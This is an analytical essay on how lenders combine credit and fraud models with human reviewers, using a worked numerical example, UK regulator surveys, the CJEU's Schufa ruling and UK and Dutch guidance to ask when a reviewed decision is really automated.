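# De facto automated decisions in consumer finance: ineffective human review and cases no one reviews

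## How a model and a reviewer share a consumer finance decision

Banks, card issuers and other lenders use statistical models to decide whom to lend to, which payments to stop and which accounts to freeze. Many keep employees in the process and say that people make the decisions with a model's help. In a *de facto automated decision*, a person formally takes part, but the model determines the outcome in practice.

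EU and UK data protection law gives customers additional rights when a firm takes a *solely automated decision*, meaning one without meaningful human involvement. *Meaningful human involvement* requires a person with the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome to consider the case before the decision takes effect. *Human intervention on request* means that someone looks at an automated decision afterwards because the customer asks. Human review also matters because models make mistakes about individual people, and lenders often cite it as the safeguard that catches them.

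### One application, from data to decision

A hypothetical applicant wants to borrow £5,000. She enters her income, rent, employer and existing debts. The lender then asks a credit bureau for her file and score. A credit bureau is a company that collects people's borrowing and repayment records from many lenders and calculates a score from them. Schufa is the best-known German one.

The lender feeds the bureau's score into its own model. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from HIIG, a German research institute for internet and society, describes this second model as a traffic light. Green means approval, red means refusal, and yellow sends the case to a risk analyst. According to HIIG, most current systems use fixed if-then rules, and adaptive AI is not yet widespread in credit assessment. "Model" here covers anything from a simple table of points to a machine-learning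 system, since either can fully determine a decision.

In our applicant's case the model produces an estimate of the probability that she will default, that is, fail to repay. The lender needs *cut-offs* to turn that estimate into a decision. Suppose it earns £400 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses £3,600 on one that she does not. With a default probability of p, the expected profit is

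400 × (1 − p) − 3,600 × p = 400 − 4,000p,

which reaches zero at p = 10%. Below 10% the loan makes money on average, and above it the loan loses money. Real lenders complicate this with affordability rules, funding costs and the capital they must hold, but the logic is similar.

When the estimate is close to the break-even point, a small error can reverse the decision, so a second look seems most worth paying for there. Our lender automatically approves applications with an estimate below 10% and refuses those above 15%. It sends everything in between to an employee, with a recommendation to refuse. Thresholds like these, together with any flags the lender adds for problems such as a missing document or a doubtful identity, make up the *referral rule*. The *reviewer* is the employee who receives the case and the model's output before the decision is made.

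The applicant's estimate is 12%, so her application goes to a reviewer. The screen shows the estimate, the recommendation and a short reason (low income relative to debts). The bureau file and her payslips are a click or two further down. She changed jobs in the middle of last month, and the model has counted half a month's pay as a full month's. With the right income, her estimate would have been 6% and the lender would have approved her automatically. A reviewer who opens the payslips can see the error within a minute, but one who reads only the top of the screen has almost no grounds to disagree, because the stated reason follows correctly from the wrong income.

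Fraud controls follow the same pattern. A model scores each card payment or transfer. The bank lets low-scoring transactions through, blocks high-scoring ones or freezes the account, and alerts an analyst to those in the middle. The main difference is that a loan application can wait a day for a reviewer, but a card payment needs an answer while the customer is at the till. A bank may therefore freeze an account before anyone reviews the case. An analyst who opens the case the next morning has no meaningful involvement in the freeze itself, but may be meaningfully involved in deciding whether to keep the account frozen.

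Firms also use referral rules where there is no score. In October 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how UK financial firms treat their customers, published examples of good and poor AI practice. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* describes one of the good examples, a firm that keeps a live list of vulnerability signals, which its chatbot uses to flag customers who may need a human adviser. This seems sensible, but like every referral rule, it refers only cases that meet its criteria, so a customer whose difficulty matches nothing on the list stays with the chatbot.

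### Two routes to de facto automation

Ineffective human review can make a decision automated in practice. In *rubber-stamping*, the reviewer confirms the recommendation without assessing whether it is right for the applicant. She may have too little time or no access to the applicant's payslips. She may also show *automation bias*, a tendency, studied in experiments, to accept a machine's output even when other information shows it to be wrong. Or she may notice the error but lack the authority to act on it. The FCA evidently regards this as a risk. Its October 2026 examples of good practice include keeping human oversight meaningful "rather than treating it as a box-ticking exercise", in the words of National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*.

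The other route is that no one reviews the case. If the invented applicant had the same half-month of pay on record but had also missed a phone bill four years ago, her estimate would be 17%, which is above the upper cut-off, and the lender would refuse her within seconds. With the right income, her estimate would be 9%. The diligent reviewer who would have opened the payslips would never receive the case, so giving that reviewer more training or time would not help this applicant.

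A referral rule can miss applicants whose estimates are badly wrong, because its thresholds use the model's own estimate and select the applicants near the cut-off. A small error changes the decision only near the cut-off, where the rule can catch it. But a large error in the data can move an estimate well past the referral band, so a person is less likely to see the worse mistakes. Flags that use other information can catch some of these cases. For instance, a lender could refer anyone whose recorded income has halved in a month, whatever the estimate.

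The second applicant's refusal is a solely automated decision, and nothing is disguised if the lender treats it as one and tells her so. The problem arises if the lender cites its team of reviewers as proof that people take its lending decisions, as if the team also reviewed the cases that never reach it. An employee who merely delivers the result can add to the impression that a person decided. In the process that HIIG describes, front-desk staff can see an applicant's score but have no authority to decide where the signal is clear. A customer refused at the desk could easily suppose that the employee had some say in the decision.

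### What counts as a false negative

People often describe both kinds of failure in terms of classification errors, and the term "false negative" causes particular confusion. In a system that sorts cases into two classes, the "positive" class is the one the system is built to find. A false negative is a positive case that the system misses, and a false positive is a case that it wrongly puts in the positive class. Because designers choose which class to call positive, the same term can describe opposite errors in different systems.

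| System | What counts as a positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud model | The payment is fraudulent | A fraud goes through |
| Model that predicts repayment | The applicant will repay | The lender refuses a good applicant |
| Model that predicts default | The applicant will default | The lender approves someone who does not repay |
| Referral rule | The case needs a person's attention | The case never reaches a person |

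The two credit models in the table may be the same model with its output reversed. A wrongly refused applicant is a false negative for one and a false positive for the other, although her treatment is the same. If the bank freezes an innocent customer's account, she is a false positive of the fraud model. If she also needed a person's attention and the referral rule did not flag her, she is a false negative of that rule, so one manager at the bank could correctly report her case as a false positive and another as a false negative.

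The last row is the relevant one for human review. Here, "false negative" without a qualifier means a case that needed a person's attention but was not flagged for it.

A bank can easily overlook the recall of the rule that decides which customers a person will look at, even if it measures the recall of its fraud model precisely. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of positives that a system finds. In the survey behind the Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 88% of the firms using AI reported that they monitor the effectiveness of their models with measures such as accuracy, precision, recall and sensitivity.

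### A worked example

Both routes can operate at once in the same lender. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications. It approves 6,000 and refuses 3,000 automatically, and sends the remaining 1,000 to reviewers with a recommendation to refuse. Of these decisions, 150 of the automatic refusals and 100 of the recommendations are wrong, meaning that the lender would have approved the applicant if it had assessed the case correctly. The reviewers overturn 30 recommendations, 20 rightly and 10 wrongly.

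| Outcome from the model | Applications | Wrong refusals | Corrected by reviewers | Left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | 6,000 | – | – | – |
| Automatic refusal | 3,000 | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Referral, recommendation to refuse | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 10,000 | 250 | 20 | 230 |

The table counts only wrong refusals. It leaves out the bad loans among the 6,000 approvals and the 10 applicants whom the reviewers approved after the model correctly recommended refusal.

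Two quantities determine how many wrong refusals the lender corrects. *Referral recall* is the share of the model's wrong outcomes that the referral rule sends to a reviewer, here 100 out of 250, or 40%. The *reviewer detection rate* is the share of the wrong recommendations put before reviewers that they correct, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. Write W for all the wrong refusals, S for those sent to a reviewer and C for those corrected. Then

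C/W = S/W × C/S,

because the S cancels. In words:

share of wrong refusals corrected = referral recall × reviewer detection rate = 100/250 × 20/100 = 8%.

The other 230 wrongly refused applicants (92%) stay refused. For 80 of them, the reviewer rubber-stamped the refusal or the review failed in some other way. The other 150 never reached a reviewer.

From the outside, this lender could look good. Its *override rate*, the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer departs from the recommendation, is 30 out of 1,000, or 3%, and two thirds of those overrides are right. The referral rule also selects wrong recommendations better than chance would. One in ten of the recommendations it sends to reviewers is wrong, compared with one in twenty of the automatic refusals. A random sample of 1,000 from the 4,000 cases that the model marked for refusal would have included about 62 wrong recommendations,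 while the rule's selection includes 100. Most of the errors are still among the automatic refusals, because there are three times as many of them as reviewed cases.

Because the two factors multiply, the share of wrong refusals corrected can't exceed either one. If the lender retrains its reviewers until they catch every wrong recommendation, the share corrected rises only to 40%, and 150 people are still wrongly refused. If it leaves the reviewers as they are and rewrites the referral rule so that every wrong refusal reaches them, the share is 20%, and 200 people are still wrongly refused. Doubling either factor alone gives 16%, and doubling both gives 32%. To correct half of the wrong refusals, the lender would need about 71% for each factor if they were equal, and neither could be below 50%.

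The formula can also be used to compare improvements. In this example, raising detection by 10 percentage points would lead reviewers to correct 10 more wrong refusals. Raising recall by 10 points would send reviewers 25 more wrong refusals, of which they would correct 5. Improving the weaker factor, here the reviewers' detection, gives the larger gain per point, though cost could change which improvement is the better choice.

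The formula is an accounting identity and holds for any numbers, but it does not imply that a lender can change one factor without affecting the other. The crudest way to reach 100% recall is to have people review all 4,000 refusals, but with the same staff, each case would get a quarter of the time, and the detection rate would probably fall. A lender can count referrals and overrides from its own records, but it cannot look up the figure of 150. Because it does not lend to the people it refuses, it never observes which of them would have repaid, and it has to estimate the errors among unreviewed cases by other means.

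### How much of finance is automated

In 2024, the Bank of England and the FCA received 118 responses to a survey of UK financial firms about AI. The firms reported that 55% of their AI use cases had some degree of automated decision-making. Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning that the system can make a range of decisions alone but is designed to have human oversight of "critical or ambiguous decisions". This is close to the referral pattern above and, read literally, comes to about 13% of all use cases. Fully autonomous decision-making accounted for 2%.

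It is easy to read too much into these percentages because each use case counts once, whether it is a credit model that decides a million applications a year or a tool that sorts one department's email. Operations and IT accounted for about 22% of the use cases in 2024, twice the share of retail banking. A third of the firms used AI to detect fraud, but that figure does not show how many let it block a payment without a person involved.

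The Bank of England and FCA published their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. Its headline figures on autonomy concern AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps with some freedom over how they do it. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full survey, which included detailed questions on agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that about 80% of these firms used agents for decision support, 46% let them execute actions within preset rules, 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The shares add up to more than 100% because one firm can use agents in several ways. At most 9% used agents, or planned to in the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes.

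The two figures of 2% can't show how full autonomy has changed since 2024, because one is a share of use cases and the other is a share of firms. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the surveys, and that the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector.

A further difficulty is that AI systems are concentrated in a few firms. According to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026), almost half of the firms reported ten or fewer AI systems, while the ten largest users accounted for 43% of all systems. The same ten accounted for 62% of the systems that firms rated highly material, roughly those with the greatest impact on the business, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey*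 (2026). Percentages of systems therefore mostly reflect a few large institutions, while percentages of firms count a small lender the same as a high-street bank.

The 2026 figures on agents may miss most of the relevant activity in consumer credit. The most common type of model in the 2024 survey, at 32% of use cases, was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees into one prediction. A scoring model of this kind is not an agent, so the lender in the worked example could refuse 3,000 people automatically and still truthfully report that it has no agent approving customer outcomes. If much credit assessment runs on if-then rules, as HIIG found in Germany, some lenders may also not think of it as AI when they fill in a survey.

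The categories also describe how firms intend their systems to work. According to Lewis Silkin's summary, most agents recommend actions while people remain responsible for the decision and its execution. A firm fits that description regardless of how many wrong recommendations its reviewers correct. I think the regulators' figures are decent evidence that UK firms rarely claim full autonomy, but very weak evidence of how often a person really decides.

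Banks elsewhere expect to automate more. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports on a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft. All but one of the banks used AI in credit and risk decisions, and 76% expected AI to make such decisions autonomously at scale by 2031. SAS and Microsoft sell AI to banks, which is a reason to treat the forecast with some caution. The forecast is compatible with the British figure of 9%, which is a one-year forecast for agents only.

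## The view that a decision is automated if the score settles it

Europe's data protection authorities and the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), classify a decision by what determined its outcome. On this view, an employee's signature does not turn a refusal into a human decision if the score had already settled it. The authorities took this position in 2017 guidelines, and the Court went further in a 2023 case about a German credit score.

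### Article 22 and fabricated involvement

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A firm may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the customer, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the customer explicitly consents. The firm must then give the customer extra information and safeguards such as human intervention on request. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a French law of 1978, under which a court could not base a decision assessing someone's behaviour solely on automated processing.

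Because Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a lender could try to avoid it by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal and then claiming that none of them rested solely on the model. In October 2017 the Article 29 Working Party, the group through which the EU's data protection authorities then coordinated, published draft guidelines that addressed this. Privacy International (2017), a campaign group, welcomed the sentence "the controller cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement", where the controller is the firm that decides why and how to use the data. The Working Party revised the guidelines in February 2018, and its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed them that May. Rijo explains that the guidelines require the person's involvement to be meaningful, so decisions still fall within Article 22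 if an employee rubber-stamps every score.

Banks objected more to the Working Party's reading of Article 22 as a prohibition, although the text speaks of a "right". A prohibition means that a lender needs one of the three exceptions before it automates any decision, whereas a right would let it automate refusals until a customer objects. The European Banking Federation's *Automated individual decision-making and profiling* (2017) argued that the article grants only a right, and added that human decisions are often biased and that automation can make them fairer and more accurate. IAPP's *Why we're concerned about the WP29's guidelines on machine learning* similarly criticised the guidelines for turning a simple right to opt out into a full prohibition. The CJEU has since sided with the Working Party, describing Article 22 as a prohibition in principle that protects people whether or not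 they invoke it.

### The Schufa judgment

The Court made that remark in a case about a woman identified in court documents as OQ. A lender had refused her a loan after receiving negative information about her from Schufa, the German credit bureau. She asked Schufa what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong. According to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), Schufa told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but cited trade secrecy and withheld the factors and their weights. It also said that it only supplied information to its clients, and that the clients made the contractual decisions.

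OQ complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner in 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether a bureau itself makes an automated decision when it calculates a score that a lender "draws strongly" on.

The answer would determine who had to explain the refusal to her. Someone subject to a solely automated decision can ask the firm that took it for "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the lender alone had taken a decision, Schufa did not have to give OQ this information about its score.

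In its judgment of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21), the CJEU worked through the conditions in Article 22:

- *There must be a decision.* The GDPR does not define the word. The Court read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness as a probability.
- *It must rest solely on automated processing.* The Court dealt with this in a single paragraph. Everyone agreed that Schufa's scoring was profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, and the question from Wiesbaden already described the score as automatically produced.
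- *It must have a legal or similarly significant effect.* Here the Court turned to the lender's behaviour. Wiesbaden had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". The Court concluded that a score with such a "determining role" in the granting of credit is itself a decision with at least a significant effect on the applicant.

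The Court found that the bureau had made an automated decision, and used the bank's conduct only to establish that the score had serious consequences. In deciding whether the decision was based "solely" on automated processing, it did not ask whether a loan officer had opened OQ's file. On this reasoning, the score would still be an automated decision even if a loan officer read every file with care, as long as poor scores nearly always ended in refusal. The Working Party's guidelines don't go that far, since they focus on whether the person's involvement is real.

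The Court supported this reading by arguing that the alternative would leave a gap in protection. If the score counted as mere preparation and only the bank made a decision, the bureau would not have to explain the score. The bank might have to explain its decision, but it generally does not know how the bureau arrived at the score. The customer could then get an explanation from neither firm. The Court saw a risk that firms would circumvent Article 22 by dividing decisions between them in this way.

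Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit bureau, as well as the lender, must now comply with Article 22. The bureau's scoring is unlawful unless an exception covers it. In Germany, the obvious candidate was a provision of the federal data protection act, but the Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about it, partly because the provision regulates how firms use scores and not how bureaus calculate them. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether the provision qualifies.

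Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court also relied on the referring court in Wiesbaden for the claims that lenders draw "strongly" on the score and that a low score leads to refusal in "almost all cases". The judgment contains no refusal rate and no sample of loan files, so it is weak evidence of how often scores settle lending decisions, though it is good authority on the legal consequences when they do.

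### The case for treating the score as one input

Schufa's position had substance. According to JD Supra's *German court asks CJEU to clarify*, credit bureaus argued that they merely calculate scores and share them with clients such as banks. Any refusal comes from the lender, which chooses how much risk to accept, looks at other information, and loses its own money if the borrower defaults.

The arithmetic of lending supports the bureaus here. The lender in the earlier example breaks even at a default probability of 10%, so it would expect to lose £80 on the applicant with a 12% estimate. A competitor that charges more and earns £600 instead of £400 on a repaid loan, with the same £3,600 loss on a default, breaks even at 600/4,200, or about 14.3%. It would expect to make 600 − 4,200 × 0.12, or £96, on the same applicant. The same probability therefore leads to a refusal at one lender and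 an approval at the other, solely because of commercial choices that the bureau does not make and may not know about.

The test could also cover almost any useful statistic. If software adds up the payments into an applicant's bank account, and a lender refuses nearly everyone whose total is close to zero, the software's provider arguably takes lending decisions, because the GDPR's definition of profiling includes the automated evaluation of a person's "economic situation". The better a statistic predicts repayment, the more often a sensible lender will follow it, and the more likely it is to count as a decision under this test. That seems perverse if Article 22 is a restriction on bad technology.

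Another objection is that the legislature wrote "solely", while a lender that draws strongly on a score may also draw on other things. The Court avoided this difficulty by treating the score as the decision, but critics could reasonably say that this makes "solely" mean something closer to "mainly".

I find the argument from the lender's commercial choices persuasive about responsibility but much less persuasive about human involvement. The lender in the example chose its cut-offs once, for everyone, so when someone applies, whether she gets the loan depends on her estimate, and no one exercises judgment about her in particular. The lender carries the risk, which is a good reason to hold it responsible alongside the bureau, and the CJEU did not release lenders from their own duties.

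The worry that the test penalises useful statistics is harder to answer. Part of the answer is that Article 22 attaches conditions and customer rights to how a decision is made, and a customer may need those rights even when the score is right about most people. OQ complained that some of the data about her was wrong, and a score that was accurate on average would not have helped her. But this does not settle where the test stops applying to a bureau or a provider of income-checking software.

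### How strong "strongly" is, and whether it covers a lender's own score

The Court described the influence a score must have in more than one way. In the ruling itself, the lender "draws strongly" on the score, while in the reasoning the score plays a "determining role". These differ slightly, because a lender could draw strongly on both a score and proof of income without either one determining the result. The language of the case was German, so "strongly" is a translation. In the Polish version, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Sprawa C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2024), the lender's choice depends on the score "w decydujący sposób" (in a decisive way), which seems a stricter test than "strongly".

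The phrase "in almost all cases" also has problems, though it looks more measurable. The finding from Wiesbaden concerned only insufficient scores. A lender might refuse nearly everyone with a poor score but still check the income of everyone with a good one, so that the score settles the decision only for people with poor scores. The Court's reasoning seems to cover such a lender. A high refusal rate also doesn't prove that the score caused the refusals. People with poor scores often have low incomes and large debts, and a lender that never saw the score might refuse most of them anyway.

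It is also unclear whether the bureau's score counts as an automated decision when it is one input to another model, as it is for the lender in the example. To measure how strongly that lender relies on the score, one could recalculate every refused applicant's estimate with an average bureau score and count how many refusals become approvals. It would be hard to deny that the score was decisive if 90% did, or to claim that it was if only 5% did, but the CJEU gave no threshold in between. The bureau can't run this calculation because it needs the lender's model. Its score might be an automated decision when one client uses it and only information when another does, and the bureau would depend on its clients to learn which.

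The judgment also does not directly cover a score that a lender calculates for itself. The Court tied its argument about the gap in protection to a situation with three parties, and an in-house score involves only the lender and the customer. The lender built or bought the model and also makes the decision, so the customer knows whom to ask for an explanation. One can argue from this that the Schufa test is unnecessary for in-house scores, and that it is enough to ask the ordinary Article 22 question of whether anyone at the lender had a meaningful part in the decision.

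The argument for extending the test is that the Court's broad notion of a "decision" does not depend on who calculates the score. It would be odd to count a bureau's score as an automated decision because poor scores nearly always led to refusal, but not a lender's own score with the same effect. On balance, limiting the test to bureau scores fits the judgment better, because the Court wrote its answer for scores that a credit information agency produces and passes to someone else. In practice, the choice matters only where a reviewer does consider the case and nearly always agrees with the score. Where nobody reviews the case, or the reviewer rubber-stamps it, the decision is solely automated either way.

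Later rulings have mostly developed the customer's right to an explanation. Rijo reports that in February 2025, in case C-203/22, the CJEU required firms to explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A firm that claims a trade secret must submit the claim to the competent authority or court and cannot simply use it to refuse an answer. In May 2025 an Austrian court followed this guidance and ordered a credit agency to supply the information within four weeks. These rulings would have helped OQ, whom Schufa turned away by citing trade secrecy, but they do not define "strongly" any more precisely.

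The largest enforcement case is from outside finance. Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. According to the authority, Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings between 2018 and 2022, without meaningful human involvement. Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making* adds that the authority requires human review to be effective and capable of changing the outcome. Uber has appealed. The fine shows that breaching Article 22 can be expensive, and a bank that freezes accounts on suspicion of fraud does something fairly similar. But the authority found that software made these decisions alone, so the case offers little guidance on a reviewer who looks at each file and almost always agrees.

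### The UK definition and the regulator's draft criteria

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended the UK's retained version of the GDPR, replacing Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. According to Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new provisions do not apply retroactively. A firm may now make most significant decisions automatically if it provides safeguards, with tighter limits where it uses sensitive data such as health records. A UK lender therefore no longer needs an exception to automate refusals, and whether a decision counts as solely automated mainly determines whether the customer gets the safeguards. This should give lenders less reason to present a model's decisions as human ones, although the safeguards still cost money.

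Article 22A also defines the category. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, set out in draft guidance of 31 March 2026 what it takes this to mean. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should:

- assess the decision at a point where doing so can affect the outcome;
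- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO does not present the list as complete. It wants the reviewer to apply the criteria to every decision about a customer, and it considers spot checks insufficient because they leave some decisions unchecked. The reviewer must be involved before the firm applies the decision to the customer, and designing the system or entering the data does not count as involvement. Firms should also record how the reviewer took part and consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which reviewers often find difficult to explain or challenge.

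In one example from the ICO's draft, a clocking-in system flags an employee for lateness, and a manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO treats this as meaningful human involvement, even though the case began with an automatic flag. In another, a bank's system decides whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit, and a person reviews the case only if the customer challenges the outcome. The ICO treats the original decision as solely automated, despite the possibility of later review.

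Fixed rules complicate this view. The ICO does not treat the system as making a decision when software applies a simple rule that a person has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. A lender might say the same of its cut-offs, since people chose them. That argument probably fails because the estimate compared with the 15% threshold is an evaluation of the applicant, even though the threshold is a human rule. The ICO reasons this way about a lettings platform that evaluates prospective tenants by their payment behaviour and past ratings. It is harder to say what follows for a simple points table, in which a person has set every number but the total is still an evaluation of the applicant. The question matters if many lenders use if-then rules, as the HIIG researchers found in Germany.

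All of this is still in draft. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that final guidance was due in the summer, but on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. According to Mondaq, a statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027. Lenders can treat the criteria as a good indication of the regulator's thinking, but the wording may change. Clearer guidance seems to be needed, since the ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) refers to evidence that firms implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

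### Both tests applied to the 10,000 applications

The lender in the earlier example refuses 3,000 applicants automatically. These refusals are solely automated decisions under both EU and UK law. The EU position is clear even without the Schufa judgment, because the GDPR's preamble describes almost exactly this situation.

Suppose the lender responds by having someone check one in twenty of the 3,000 automatic refusals. The 2,850 unchecked refusals remain solely automated under the ICO's draft. The 150 checked refusals count as human decisions only if the check comes before the refusal takes effect and meets the other criteria. An audit at the end of the month may help find faults in the model, but it comes too late to change how any refusal in the sample is classified.

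The 1,000 referred applications are more difficult. The reviewers approve 30 and refuse 970, so 97% of the recommendations to refuse end in refusal. Including the automatic refusals, the lender turns down 3,970 of the 4,000 applicants the model marked for refusal, or 99.25%. If the Schufa test covers in-house scores, either figure looks like "almost all cases".

If the reviewers were perfect, they would overturn all 100 wrong recommendations and no right ones. They would still refuse 900 of the 1,000 referred applicants, or 90%, and the lender would turn down 3,900 of the 4,000, or 97.5%. Perfect review would therefore change the lender's overall figure by less than two percentage points. A test based only on how often refusal follows a poor score would barely distinguish excellent reviewers from the ones in the example, who miss four out of five errors. This is a good reason not to turn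 "almost all cases" into a numerical threshold for in-house scores.

The ICO's criteria avoid this problem because they concern what the reviewer does in each case. For the applicant with the 12% estimate, a reviewer who opens the payslips, understands the model's output and has the authority to approve the loan is meaningfully involved. A reviewer who reads only the top of the screen is not meaningfully involved, because they have not considered the relevant data.

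| Cases in the example | Article 22 GDPR | ICO's draft criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic refusals | Solely automated | Solely automated |
| Referred, and the reviewer confirms the refusal without looking at the file | Solely automated, because the involvement is not real | Solely automated |
| Referred, and a competent reviewer studies the file and agrees with the model | Probably not solely automated, unless the Schufa test extends to in-house scores | Meaningful human involvement |
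| Referred, and a competent reviewer studies the file and approves the loan | Not solely automated | Meaningful human involvement |

The lender's outcome figures do not show how many referred cases belong in each row. Of the 970 refusals that reviewers confirmed, 890 were right and 80 were wrong, but a reviewer can confirm a correct refusal without reading the file or miss an error after studying it carefully. The 30 approvals prove only that reviewers have some power to depart from the recommendation. This is presumably why the ICO wants a record of how the person took part, although the record's usefulness depends on what the reviewer writes in it.

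The criteria apply case by case, so two applicants refused on the same day, with the same estimate and the same letter, may have different rights. A UK lender that can't tell which applicants are entitled to the safeguards for automated decisions could give those safeguards to all 1,000. The ICO recommends a similar approach when a firm can't reliably tell which customers a decision significantly affects.

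## The view that human review works when it is properly designed

The reviewers at the example lender correct only 20 of the 100 wrong recommendations they receive. Many regulators and researchers would blame the lender for most of the other 80. They think reviewers fail because they work in poor conditions, and that a lender can improve those conditions until its reviewers resemble the informed, trained and independent person described in the ICO's draft criteria.

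The model counted half a month's pay as a full month's for the applicant with the 12% estimate. Most competent reviewers would confirm her refusal if they had two minutes for each case and their manager asked questions only when someone they had approved failed to repay. Hiring a more careful reviewer might help a little, but putting the payslip next to the recorded income would probably help more.

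The argument depends on the empirical claim that better conditions raise the detection rate by a useful amount. If reviewers still miss most errors after a redesign, supporters can always reply that the conditions were not yet good enough. A lender that takes the view seriously should therefore decide in advance which conditions it will provide and what detection rate would count as success, so that an experiment could prove the claim wrong.

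### The Dutch guidance

The most detailed official version of this view is the Dutch data protection authority's guidance for the people who design human review and the employees who carry it out. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) is the consultation draft from March 2025. The authority published the final version on 23 July that year. Its announcement, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), gives the evaluation of a loan application as an example of the decisions the guidance is meant for.

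The final guidance has four parts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The draft divides the same four into these topics:

| Part | Topics in the draft | A question for the example lender |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Relevant factors, discretion, competence | Can the reviewer use facts that the model lacked? |
| Technology and design | Automation bias, algorithm aversion, interface, amount, context and order of data, routine | What does the reviewer see, and in what order? |
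| Process | Timing, workload, authority, support | Does the reviewer have the time and power to change the outcome? |
| Governance | Implementation, training, testing and monitoring | How does the lender know that review works? |

*Algorithm aversion*, the opposite of automation bias, is a tendency to reject a model's output even when it is right. A good design has to guard against both. If 100 of a model's 1,000 recommended refusals were wrong, a reviewer who overturned all 1,000 would correct those 100 but also approve 900 people the lender should have refused.

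The authority describes its draft as a tool and not a checklist, because not every question suits every process. PPC Land reported that some organisations asked during the consultation whether the final text would be binding or advisory. Digital Policy Alert's summary uses verbs such as "requires" and "mandates", which suggest more force than the authority claims for the draft. The guidance still matters legally, because it shows how the authority interprets Article 22 of the GDPR. The authority warns that a decision could still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to judge which information is relevant.

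The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also concedes to sceptics that people have biases a model may lack, can struggle to weigh many factors at once, and do not always reason more transparently than a model. It expects that firms can fairly easily organise meaningful review around fixed if-then rules, but sees more difficulty with machine learning, where a computer works out the link between input and output. It also warns that focusing on the details of review can distract a firm from asking whether it should make this kind of decision at all.

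### Redesigning the lending queue

A reviewer who reads "refuse" first may spend the remaining time looking for reasons to refuse. The lender can instead open the case with only the application and documents, and show the model's 12% estimate and recommendation after the reviewer has recorded a provisional decision with a one-line reason. To form any view of our applicant, the reviewer has to open the payslips and establish her income. When the screen then shows "low income relative to debts" as the reason for refusal, the reviewer already has a different income in mind and can see that something is wrong.

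The Dutch authority's draft describes a similar arrangement in a delivery company's complaints department. For each complaint about a delivery person, an algorithm considers the customer's rating and an employee judges whether the complaint is specific and serious enough. The company decides only after the employee has made that judgment.

This measure has a weakness in our lender's queue, where all 1,000 referred cases come with a recommendation to refuse. Reviewers know the model's recommendation before they open the file, so hiding the estimate would hide only how close the case was. For a first judgment to be independent, the queue would also have to contain cases the model recommended approving, or cases the lender had picked at random.

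The display can also push the reviewer towards one answer. A large red "12% DEFAULT RISK" looks like an instruction. A more neutral screen would show that about 12 in 100 applicants with this estimate fail to repay and 88 repay, and that the lender breaks even when 10 in 100 fail to repay. On the earlier figures, the lender would expect to lose £80 by approving her, which is not much on a £5,000 loan. With the neutral screen, the reviewer can see that the decision is close and that a modest correction to the data could reverse it. But an estimate based on half a month's pay is wrong however it is presented, so the screen should also show where each important figure came from, ideally next to the document that supports it.

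The most valuable measure is probably giving reviewers access to information that the model lacked. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives two examples. A misplaced comma can make an amount look large enough to suggest fraud, but a person would recognise the typing error. An empty address field can lead to a wrong conclusion when the customer has a protected address. The authority also asks firms whether reviewers can disregard, add to or correct the data in the algorithm.

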